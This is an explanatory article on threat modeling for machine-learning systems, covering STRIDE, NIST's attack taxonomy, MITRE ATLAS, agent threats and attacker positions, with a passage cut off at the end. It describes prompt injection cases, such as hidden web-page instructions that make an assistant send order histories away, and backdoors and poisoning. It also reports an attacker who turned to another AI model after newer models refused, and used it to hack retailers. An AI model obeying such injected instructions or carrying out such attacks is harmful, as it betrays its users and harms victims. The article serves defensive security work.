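# Threat modeling for machine-learning systems

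## What threat modeling asks, and what machine learning changes

Threat modeling is the practice of working out what a system has to protect, who might attack it, how, and for what gain, before anyone tests the system or pays for defences. The result is a threat model, a written account of those answers, the attacker's access, and what is out of scope. The practice comes from software security, and engineers now also apply it to machine-learning systems. These are built around a model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a bank's fraud filter, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a model trained on a great deal of text to produce more text), and an agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it browse, send mail or run code.

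### The four questions

Fifteen practitioners and researchers wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short common statement of the method that Tufts University dates to 2020. Under *What is threat modeling?*, it lists four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The questions come from an earlier book by the security engineer Adam Shostack, whose *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) words the last one "Did we do a good job?" The Manifesto's "enough" is worth keeping because no system is ever free of threats, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

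In the University of Wisconsin's course chapter on threat modeling, the team answers the first question by listing users, components, data and trust boundaries, which are places where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system. For a dental practice that lets patients book online, the users are patients and two receptionists. The components are a web page, a database and a program that emails confirmations, and the most important boundary lies between the public page and the database.

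The second question is what can go wrong. Suppose each confirmation email carries a link that ends in the appointment number. A patient with number 1041 can type 1042 and read a stranger's name, telephone number and treatment, and a ten-line script could collect every patient's details. Someone else might book every slot for a month under false names. Checklists such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six kinds, help a team think of more. The practice could then replace the numbers with long random strings, and it might leave false bookings to the receptionists because such bookings are rare. To answer the fourth question, someone tries the same attack after the repair. The team also repeats the exercise when the practice starts taking card payments, because the answer to the first question has changed.

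Threat modeling relies mostly on five terms. An asset is anything whose loss, theft, corruption or outage would harm its owner or users, such as the patient records or the appointment book. A threat is a harmful thing someone could do, such as copying the records. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets them do it, such as the guessable link. Risk is the likelihood of the threat combined with the harm it would do. A control is a safeguard that reduces the likelihood or the harm, such as the random string.

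Vulnerability and risk are different, though people who come to security from machine learning often treat them as the same thing. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that makes a face recognition model miss the wearer or take the wearer for someone else. If an app that sorts family photographs had this weakness, anyone with a printer could exploit it, but the security risk would be tiny because nobody gains by being misidentified in a family album.

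Suppose that a similar model controls access to unemployment benefits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks on ID.me, a company that checked identities for several US state agencies. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks or deepfakes (faked pictures or videos of someone else). Federal prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud, and nobody in either account used printed frames.

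The photo app's weakness may still be worth fixing as an ordinary fault if it mislabels people by accident. The risk can also change even if the model doesn't. If the app's owner later lets a face match approve purchases, attackers will have a reason to exploit the weakness.

### The life of a model

Identifying what can go wrong with a model requires knowing how it is built. The steps are much the same for a fraud filter and a language model, and outsiders can reach every one of them.

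| Step | What happens | Where an outsider can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer gathers examples: past transactions, emails, text and images from the web | Anyone who sends the emails, writes the web pages or buys a web domain to which a public dataset links |
| Training | An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until its errors on the examples shrink | Suppliers of labels, code or computing power; participants who send in updates when many parties train one model together |
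| Storage | The developer saves the parameters as a file; many teams download another firm's file and skip most of the training | An intruder who copies or alters the file; a publisher who offers a model with hidden behaviour |
| Deployment | Engineers connect the model to an application and give it instructions, documents and sometimes tools | Anyone who can edit the documents, web pages or plug-ins on which the application will draw |
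| Use | Inputs go in and predictions or text come out | Every user, and everyone whose content a user passes to the model |
| Retraining | The developer updates the model on newer data, often data from its own use | The same people as during use, who can now influence future behaviour |

Several organisations usually share the work of building a generative system, which produces text or images. One firm trains a large general-purpose model, a second adapts it, and a third builds the product. A weakness in the first firm's model can therefore appear in many products whose makers never saw the training data.

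### The main attack families

Poisoning means planting or altering training data to change what a model learns. The term also covers direct tampering with the model's parameters. In an early demonstration of data poisoning, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Researchers in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. Poisoning is the usual way to install a backdoor. An accuracy test on ordinary images may well miss it because those images don't contain the trigger.

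Evasion changes an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, without altering the model. For example, black and white stickers on a road sign can make a sign detector misidentify the sign.

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy of it. For example, a competitor might send many queries to a paid prediction service and train a substitute on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact extraction is impossible, but a substitute with similar performance is often all the attacker wants. The attacker can also practise other attacks on the substitute.

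In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data has learned the neighbour's diagnosis. The simplest version uses the tendency of models to make smaller errors on examples they trained on. The attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold.

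In direct prompt injection, the user of a language model types instructions that override those of the application's designer. For example, a customer might ask a shop's chatbot to repeat everything in the conversation and receive its confidential instructions. In one set of experiments, a handful of such fixed requests recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions for certain models and datasets. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get around the restrictions on a model's output. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. The victim is usually the assistant's user.

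Vassilev and colleagues classify all these attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's objective, capabilities, and knowledge of the model, which ranges from full (white-box) to almost none (black-box). They list three objectives for both types of system: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong results that suit the attacker, and extracting private information. For generative systems they add a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker wants output that the owner has tried to prevent.

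The 2025 edition is still current. NIST (2026) released a draft successor focused on attacks against agents on 9 November, and is taking comments until 18 December.

The taxonomy is hard to improve on as an aid to the second of the four questions. But Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide what to build or use in light of these attacks, and they recommend no level of acceptable risk, because that depends on the application. To turn the list of attacks into a threat model, a team must still add who would have a motive to carry them out and what harm the owner would suffer if they succeeded.

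### What machine learning changes

The four questions apply to a model just as they do to the dentist's booking page, but some of the answers differ, for three reasons.

Part of the system's behaviour now comes from data that other people may write. An outsider has to break into the booking page to change its behaviour, but can try to change a spam filter's by sending it mail. Around 2016 attackers did this to Gmail, with several campaigns of millions of emails meant to shift the filter. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it. Someone also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, so that the service would misclassify it. All three attacks relied on the systems continuing to learn after release. Vassilev and colleagues still consider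 poisoning difficult in practice, since it takes some control over training, and their list of documented cases is short. Outsiders have far less opportunity to poison a model that its owner trains once, on in-house records.

Inputs can also act as instructions. Older software has a similar problem called SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program executes them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because the designer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a retrieved web page all arrive as one stream of text. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to rank some sources above others, and both help, but neither gives full protection. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume injection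 will sometimes succeed and limit what the model can reach. A fraud filter that only turns rows of numbers into scores does not have this problem.

Finally, developers often cannot patch a flaw in a model the way they would patch a software bug. A programmer can fix the booking page by finding and changing the faulty line, but when a model misreads a road sign, the error arises from all its parameters together. The developer can retrain the model on examples of the attack with correct labels, which makes it more resistant but usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other defences have often failed. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another group got past 13 published defences by designing attacks for each.

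Theoretical results support the same conclusion. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof in support of securing AI systems by continuously monitoring and updating them. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

Much of a machine-learning system is still ordinary software, which engineers can patch as usual. Limiting permissions also helps, since an assistant with no permission to move money cannot move it, whatever an attacker gets it to write.

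### Why the analysis comes before the tests

Even if some harmful prompt always exists, testing for one can be useful because finding it can take a great deal of work, and attackers give up. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing can close off enough routes to make an attack take more effort or skill than would-be attackers have. This argument only works if the testers know which attackers they are trying to stop.

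Suppose a team sends 1,000 hostile prompts to a shop's support assistant and ten succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, an attacker who makes *n* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a customer who tries five times has about a 5% chance, while someone who runs a script 500 times has a chance above 99%. (Real attempts are not independent, and a patient attacker learns from failures, so the second figure may be too low.) The harm matters as much as the number of tries. The shop could probably tolerate either probability if success means a rude poem, but not the second if it means a £400 refund to a stranger. The team therefore can't tell whether the assistant passed the test without specifying an attacker, a budget and a pass mark.

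A test can also simulate the wrong attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake log-in pages that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image model had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to get past it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation algorithms common in the research literature. A team that tested only with those algorithms would have learned little about its actual attackers. The sample may have missed more skilled attackers, because a page that fooled the detector completely would never have been marked uncertain.

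A simpler argument for threat modeling concerns money and time. Companies often hire specialists to break into their systems, which is called penetration testing, and then fix the flaws found. The guide *Threat Modeling* calls such findings "random" and recommends starting from the design, so that effort goes to the systems that matter most. Open-ended probing is still useful, especially for finding threats that nobody had listed. When it finds one, the team returns to the second question and asks who would want to exploit it.

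## Assets, trust boundaries and the use of STRIDE

A team usually answers the question "what are we working on?" with an asset inventory, which lists what the system has to protect, and a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves between its parts. The team can then go through both with a checklist such as STRIDE and ask what could go wrong at each point.

### The asset inventory

Suppose a shop's support assistant answers customers' questions, looks up their orders, reads help pages and product reviews, and issues refunds. The shop built it by further training another firm's language model on old support conversations, which staff had labelled as good or bad.

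| Asset | In the shop's assistant | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old support conversations | Customers' private details leak, or someone plants false conversations |
| Labels | The staff's ratings | Someone reverses them, and the assistant learns to imitate bad answers |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | A file on the shop's server | A competitor copies the file, or an intruder replaces it |
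| Prompts | The shop's confidential instructions and customers' messages | Outsiders read them or override them |
| Outputs | Answers and refund decisions | The assistant makes false promises in the shop's name |
| Tool permissions | Access to orders and refunds | Someone else uses them to take money or records |
| Users' safety | Customers who ask how to use a gas heater | Someone gets hurt after following bad advice |

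Users' safety is easy to leave off a list of assets because it isn't a file or a password. Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), tells teams to identify model actions that could harm customers online or physically.

Most systems also have ordinary assets. In Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger analyses Husky AI, a small web service that decides whether a photograph shows a husky. Its core assets include the images and the stored model, along with a programming notebook, a key to the search service that supplied the images, and the keys for logging in to the server.

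An inventory should also record what each asset is worth. Rehberger accepts the risk that someone will copy the Husky AI model, which would already be public if not for a limit on file uploads. The same theft could ruin a company that sells access to its model.

Some assets matter mainly because they protect others. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) gives the example of encrypted personal data, which a thief can use only by reading the key as well. Similarly, the shop's confidential instructions have little value in themselves, but a fraudster could learn from them when the assistant approves a refund without asking staff.

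### The data-flow diagram

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of element in a basic data-flow diagram: external entities (people and systems outside the system under study), processes (programs that do something with data), data stores, and the data flows between them.

For the shop, the team draws the customer as an external entity and the assistant and the refund program as processes. It adds stores for the orders, reviews, help pages and model file, and an arrow for each movement of data. Finally, it marks every arrow that crosses a trust boundary, ideally noting who can influence the data and what the data can affect.

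| Flow across a boundary | Who can influence the data | What the data can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message to the assistant | Any customer | That customer's answer or refund |
| Product review to the assistant | Anyone who can post a review | Other customers' answers and refunds |
| Assistant's output to the refund program | Anyone whose text the assistant has read | The shop's money |
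| Old conversations to the training program | Past customers and the staff who rate them | All future answers |
| Supplier's model file to the shop's server | The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems | All future answers |

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) gives a larger example, a healthcare assistant with eight trust zones, including separate ones for users, outside resources, the language model, model management and logging. The analysis treats flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in drawing the zones can hide a threat. If the shop put its review database and its assistant in a single zone labelled "our servers", the analysis would miss the threat of a hostile review.

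Teams often miss this boundary because the review arrives from the shop's own database over an encrypted connection. Encryption and login checks can establish which computer sent the text, but not whether the review's author is trustworthy. That may matter little on an ordinary web page, which only displays the review, but a language model may follow instructions in it.

The training set is also easy to miss, because a diagram of the running product starts with a finished model, which another team may have trained months earlier. Marshall and colleagues therefore include training data, and the systems that store them, in the threat model. They advise teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and their provider. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on oil prices from a well-known website. Someone later breaks into the website and alters the prices, and nothing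 in the company's own systems reveals the change.

Marshall and colleagues present this as a new way of viewing trust boundaries. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Adam Shostack was puzzled by the claim, because any complete diagram already tracks where data come from. He seems right, and the definition of a trust boundary can stay as it is, provided that the team's diagram includes the training process as well as the product.

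### The six STRIDE categories

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft. Each letter stands for a kind of threat that violates one property a secure system should have.

| Category | Property it violates | Example in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An intruder's server poses as the training platform and receives the company's data |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes labels in the training set |
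| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An engineer replaces the production model and denies it, and no log shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider works out whether a patient's record was in the training data |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone submits huge documents that use up the model's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer gets the assistant to open records that only staff may see |

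An analyst can apply the six STRIDE categories to each element of the diagram or to each interaction between elements. Rehberger recommends trying to find at least one threat in every category for every asset, and warns that people often forget repudiation.

STRIDE's lists of threats grow quickly. Microsoft's threat-modeling software generated 96 threats for Husky AI, many of them repetitive. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, lists this growth and the dependence on a good diagram among STRIDE's known weaknesses. STRIDE also has no built-in way to rank threats or to record who the attacker is.

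### Microsoft's 2019 guidance

Marshall and colleagues wrote their guidance so that security engineers and data scientists could discuss threats to models without learning each other's field. Much of it consists of review questions, such as how the team would notice poisoned data, whether it trains on material that users submit, whether it can go back to an earlier version of the model, and whether the model returns raw confidence scores, which can help an outsider copy it.

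The rest of the document describes 11 threats. Most entries include countermeasures, a severity and a "traditional parallel", which is the kind of ordinary software attack that the threat resembles. The parallels do not always fit. For model extraction, Marshall and colleagues suggest read-only tampering or information disclosure, and end the entry with a question mark. They classify membership inference as a privacy issue rather than a security issue.

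Marshall and colleagues call data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because standard defences were lacking and developers relied on unchecked public data. In its later taxonomy, NIST is more cautious about how practical poisoning is. Marshall and colleagues also say that breaking the ordinary software underneath a model is still easier than attacking the model. Their list of 11 threats doesn't include prompt injection, so a team that uses the list today needs to add it.

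Shostack welcomed the guidance but worried that so many review questions would make threat modeling look like an inspection just before launch. He suggested changing "how would you know?" to "how will you know?", so that teams ask about poisoned data while they can still choose another source. He also noticed that three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity. The documents had very little on bias, he added, such as face recognition that works less well for some racial groups.

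### STRIDE-AI

Marshall and colleagues organised their guidance around attacks. Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI* (2021), organise theirs around assets. They begin by redefining the six properties for models:

- **Authenticity:** the model verifiably produced the output.
- **Integrity:** unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information that the model uses or generates during its life.
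- **Non-repudiation:** nobody can deny that the model produced an output.
- **Confidentiality:** using the model exposes only its input and output.
- **Availability:** the model gives useful outputs that differ clearly from random noise.
- **Authorisation:** only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs.

Availability differs the most from its usual meaning. An ordinary server is available if it responds, but a model that responds instantly with nonsense is considered unavailable here because its output is unusable.

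Confidentiality can also be defined more exactly. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. Suppose we replace one example *e* with a random example *r* and train a second model *F*′ on the new set, *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}. The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* can infer no more about *e* than someone who observes *F*′. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fail this test by design because they must store their training data to find the example most similar to each new item.

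Mauri and Damiani then work out how each data asset could fail, with or without an attacker. Labelled data fail if someone removes enough examples, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. Validation data are more fragile, because one altered example may raise the validation error enough to end training too early. Developers use that error to decide when to stop, since a rise suggests that the model is memorising its training set. Raw data often fail through honest sampling mistakes, but companies have also reportedly released biased data in the hope that competitors would train on them. Mauri and Damiani match each failure to the properties it breaks, and those properties to the STRIDE threats.

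One industrial case is a system at Light-source, a large European renewable-energy company, that predicts equipment failures. Sensors at power stations send readings to a data logger, which signs them cryptographically. The company's platform later adds labels and sends the training set to a separate machine-learning platform.

For this stream of training data, the properties that matter are integrity and authenticity, so the threats are tampering and spoofing. Mauri and Damiani found that an attacker could tamper with the data by injecting false readings or by flipping the labels of genuine ones. The loggers' signatures rule out false readings but don't protect the labels, because the platform adds those after the logger has signed.

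An engineer who knew only that the loggers sign their data might have ruled out tampering. A second signature after labelling would help, although it wouldn't stop someone who controlled the labelling. Mauri and Damiani rated tampering and spoofing as medium risks. They did not attack the system, so the case gives no evidence of how hard label flipping would be in practice.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a framework that is separate from STRIDE, despite its similar name. In a sandbox test on one chatbot, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 80% to 15%.

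### An altered image and a hidden instruction

Rehberger found most attacks on machine learning easy to place in STRIDE but had trouble with one in which an attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, causing a model to misclassify it. The main text of the Husky AI analysis lists this attack as spoofing, because the attacker tricks the model, while the appendix lists it as tampering.

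Others also classify the attack differently. Marshall and colleagues compare it to elevation of privilege if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model outputs, and to denial of service if the attacker accepts any wrong class. Mauri and Damiani list it as an attack on raw data, and the threats they give for raw data include spoofing and elevation of privilege but not tampering.

The choice of STRIDE category matters because it points the team towards certain controls. Microsoft's documents included a scenario in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image and needs no special privileges. Shostack drew the system and disagreed, because someone who has altered a copy of the scan still needs permission to write to the hospital's image store before the model will see it. "Tampering" suits this case well because it points to restricting access to the store and checking that images have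 not changed.

Suppose a clinic alters a scan before submitting it so that an insurer will pay for unnecessary treatment. The clinic is allowed to submit scans, and a signature would only confirm that the scan came from the clinic. The insurer needs a model that is harder to fool, or a doctor's second opinion.

The clinic's attack also fits poorly with the properties in STRIDE-AI. The clinic is an authorised user, no third party has changed anything, and the model did produce the output. A confident wrong diagnosis doesn't look like random noise either. Only the word "useful" in the definition of availability seems to cover it.

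An instruction hidden in a web page fits several STRIDE categories. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to compare a heater with one on another site, where the site's owner has hidden an instruction to send the customer's order history to an outside address. The instruction passes for a request from the customer (spoofing) and changes what the assistant does (tampering), even though the owner had the right to edit the page. It also uses the assistant's access to the orders (elevation of privilege) to send them to a stranger (information disclosure).

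*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to a standard for connecting language models to tools. Most of the threats fall under tampering and information disclosure. The most common attacks are prompt injection and tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, divides tampering into two categories. Hostile data can cross one trust boundary when a program assembles the model's prompt, and a different one when a program loads or runs the agent's tools. Different components guard these boundaries, so if the shop's team writes only "tampering" beside the assistant, they may filter web pages but forget to check where the assistant sends order histories.

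### Whether STRIDE is enough

One argument for using STRIDE unchanged is that an attack harms a system by violating at least one of six properties that its owner or users need, and STRIDE has a category for the violation of each. A team that considers all six categories for every part of a complete diagram would therefore miss nothing. On this view, the hard cases show only that some threats fit more than one category, which does no harm if the team records them somewhere. Engineers also already know STRIDE, and it does not need a new category for every new attack. In 2020 Shostack was exploring this approach in his own courses.

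The clinic's altered scan raises some doubt about whether the six properties cover everything. But even if they do, the conclusion does not follow, because having a category for a threat does not help an analyst think of it. "Tampering" covers invisible changes to an image, but an analyst who has never heard of such changes is unlikely to list them. Shostack did not expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover them unless the analysts had special training.

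Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modeling methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. The system's diagram had 10 processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows. The researchers compared the methods on the four processes that use generative AI, against a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation.

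The STRIDE-based method identified prompt injection in none of the four processes, while the other two methods identified it in all four. One of the company's developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

The comparison covers only one system, and the researchers chose how to match each method's findings to the OWASP list. The STRIDE-based method came with its own list of attacks on models, which didn't include prompt injection. An analyst who already knew about prompt injection could have found a place for it in STRIDE, so the gap seems to come from the examples analysts were given rather than the six categories. Better examples did not solve everything, since all three methods missed five of the ten risks, including weaknesses in suppliers' components and agents with too much power.

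A sensible compromise is to take possible attacks from an up-to-date catalogue, then use STRIDE to look for parts of the diagram the team has neglected.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a free catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways to achieve them. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics and 57 case studies. It has about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a security training organisation, also counts 35 countermeasures.

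ATLAS is growing fast, so a threat model should record which release the team used. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now issues monthly releases and has expanded ATLAS's coverage of language models and agents.

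In one case study, Microsoft's internal attack team combined several techniques in 2020 against a model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a copy, searched for inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. A STRIDE table might list the copying under information disclosure and the false approvals under elevation of privilege, without showing that the first made the second possible.

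ATLAS also includes attacks that no criminal is known to have used. Its weakest evidence label, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter describe a way to filter techniques by label, which a team with little time could use to start with the better-established ones.

### Systems and agents that change

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel find catalogues such as ATLAS hard to apply in practice, because a team has to trace each attack separately, step by step, through its own product and may be unable to see how a supplier trained the model. Their asset-centred method lets the team analyse the product once and reuse the result.

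For each asset, the team records what an attacker could do to it, such as read it, change it or add to it. For a component from an outside supplier, the team also records what an attacker might already have done to it, and justifies that assumption with the supplier's reputation, records of the component's origin, or the scrutiny it has received. The team then lists the minimum abilities each known attack requires. An attack is in scope if each of its requirements is met by at least one of the abilities the team has recorded as possible.

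To plant and use a backdoor in a filter that blocks offensive advertisements, an attacker must be able to add examples to the training data and submit an advertisement that contains the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to read or change anyone else's data, so a team that recorded only read and write permissions could miss the threat.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried the method on a system that answers questions from company documents. They judged the document database well protected and identified the filter around the language model as the weak point, which let them concentrate the countermeasures there. They don't report testing this judgment by attacking the system. The system was also not an agent, although agents are the main reason they give for the method.

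The method should still help when an agent gains new permissions. If the shop lets its assistant send email, the team adds that permission to the inventory and repeats the comparison. An attacker might now be able to write a product review that makes the assistant email a customer's order history to a stranger.

An agent's behaviour can also vary without any change to its design. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* addresses this with ten phases of analysis and seven layers, from the language model up to the users, services and other agents around it. It warns that agents may cross trust boundaries unpredictably, depending on what the model writes. For example, an agent could send sensitive data somewhere its designers never intended. The diagram should therefore show every route the agent's permissions allow, not only those the designers expect.

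At each trust boundary crossing, the analyst checks how the system verifies the caller's identity and permissions, validates inputs and keeps logs. If the caller is an agent, the analyst also checks whether it passes on the user's identity. For example, if a shop's AI assistant logs in to the order database with an account that can read every order, a customer might get it to reveal another customer's purchases. The database should check which customer is asking, as well as whether the request came from the assistant.

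MAESTRO also covers failures that spread between layers. For example, an assistant's model might make up a refund policy that another program saves among the help pages. The assistant could later retrieve the policy as fact and pay refunds based on it. An analyst who examined the model, the help pages and the refund program separately could easily miss this failure.

Ten phases are a lot of work for a small team. Developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted templates, short training sessions and integration with their existing task-tracking software. A small team could start with the trust-boundary crossings, because controls there are the main defence when nobody approves an agent's actions individually.

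## Who attacks machine-learning systems

A data-flow diagram shows where someone could attack a system, and the team must then describe who would attack it. An attacker is a person or organisation that would deliberately make the system fail its owner or users. For most purposes, it is enough to describe an attacker's position, resources and skill. Position is the attacker's existing relationship with the system, which determines what they can access before they break into anything. Resources are money, time, staff and computing power. Skill is the ability to find and exploit a weakness.

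Labels such as "hacker" and "nation state" don't specify any of the three. If the team behind the shop's support assistant writes "hacker" in its threat model, the word could mean a stranger who scans the internet for weak passwords, a customer with a cleverly worded message, or an engineer with access to the training server. "Nation state" is also ambiguous. An intelligence service has government money, but it may assign only one junior officer to the shop for one afternoon, and it can open a customer account or bribe an employee. The difference between state-backed groups and ordinary criminals is also shrinking. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both increasingly use AI to automate their attacks.

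Security engineers also divide threats into insider and outsider. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines an insider threat as one that starts inside the system, usually with a trusted person such as an employee. This division describes an attacker's position too coarsely. A customer is an outsider but has legitimate access that a stranger lacks, and a supplier's code can run inside the company even if nobody from the supplier logs in.

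### Six positions

| Position | What it can touch in the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Stranger | Whatever faces the internet, such as log-in pages and forgotten servers |
| Customer | The chat window: messages go in, answers and refunds come out |
| Author of content the model reads | Product reviews, web pages and emails, usually without seeing the assistant's answer |
| Data contributor | Conversations or ratings that later train the model |
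| Supplier | The original model file and the software packages around it |
| Employee | Training code, data, weights or logs, depending on the job |

One person can hold several positions. A shopper who chats with the assistant and posts a review is both a customer and an author of content, and becomes a data contributor if the shop later trains a model on the chat.

An attacker's position also depends on which system the team is analysing. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Gambit reconstructed from the attacker's own server. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies, taking at least 600,000 payment card records from two of them. The attacker was a stranger to the retailers but a paying customer of the developers whose AI models carried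 out the attacks. After newer models refused the requests, the attacker turned to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The retailers and Anthropic would therefore record the same attacker in different positions, with different kinds of access.

Most customers who attack a model have more modest aims, though companies that copy a rival's model by questioning it are customers too.

Phishers whose pages evaded a commercial detector held the third position, because they controlled only the pages that the detector examined. Sometimes they could evade it just by cropping or blurring an image. The spammers who tried to shift Gmail's filter were data contributors, because Gmail kept training the filter on the mail they sent.

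### Suppliers

A supplier can access more than a customer can because its software runs on the buyer's machines with the buyer's permissions. LiteLLM, for example, is a free package that lets a program call many companies' language models in the same way. In March 2026, attackers published versions that stole passwords, keys and files from the machines that installed them.

LiteLLM's developers were victims themselves. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index where Python programmers get their packages, traces the attack to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. The attackers used the compromised scanner to obtain a token, which works like a password for programs, and then used the token to publish malicious versions under LiteLLM's name. These versions stayed up for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50%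 of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version by default, so the attackers didn't have to persuade those users to choose theirs. Any publishing tokens the attackers found on machines that installed the malicious versions could give them control of more packages.

So an outsider can gain the access a team has given to a supplier. A team that asks only whether it trusts LiteLLM's developers will miss this threat. It should ask what the package could do on its servers if someone else wrote the next version. The risk also remained after the first repair. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at the end of March the company began to publish through a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October someone compromised the release pipeline and published another version that stole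 credentials.

A model file can also carry an attack. Some file formats store instructions along with the model's parameters, and a computer may run them when it loads the file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no access to the victim's system. The attacker uploads a malicious model to a public library such as Hugging Face, or emails it to the victim, and waits for someone to run it.

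Safer file formats have helped less than their designers hoped. In early 2025, researchers disclosed that a file in the supposedly safe .keras format could run an attacker's code when loaded, even with safe mode on. Hugging Face added detection rules from an outside firm, Protect AI, but other scanners on the site still failed to detect such files weeks later.

### Employees

An employee may already have access that an outsider would have to steal. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern over alleged sabotage of a model-training project. TechNode (2024) reports that the company accused him of tampering with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with resource allocation. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

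Accounts of the harm differ. Fortune (2024) describes social media posts that put the damage at up to $10 million, and others that said the culprit sat in meetings about the problem, "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance said the tampering disrupted only one research project and did not affect its official projects or other business. All of these claims are allegations. The lawsuit was unusual. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that Chinese companies often sue employees but rarely sue an intern or seek so much money.

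Xu (2024) reports that a paper the intern had co-written won a prize at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the field's leading conferences, so he was not a beginner. He also needed little money, since ByteDance was paying for the computers. If ByteDance's allegations are true, a threat model that listed what each person's account could change would have been a better guide to the risk he posed than one that ranked staff by seniority, which would have put him near the bottom.

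### A formal description

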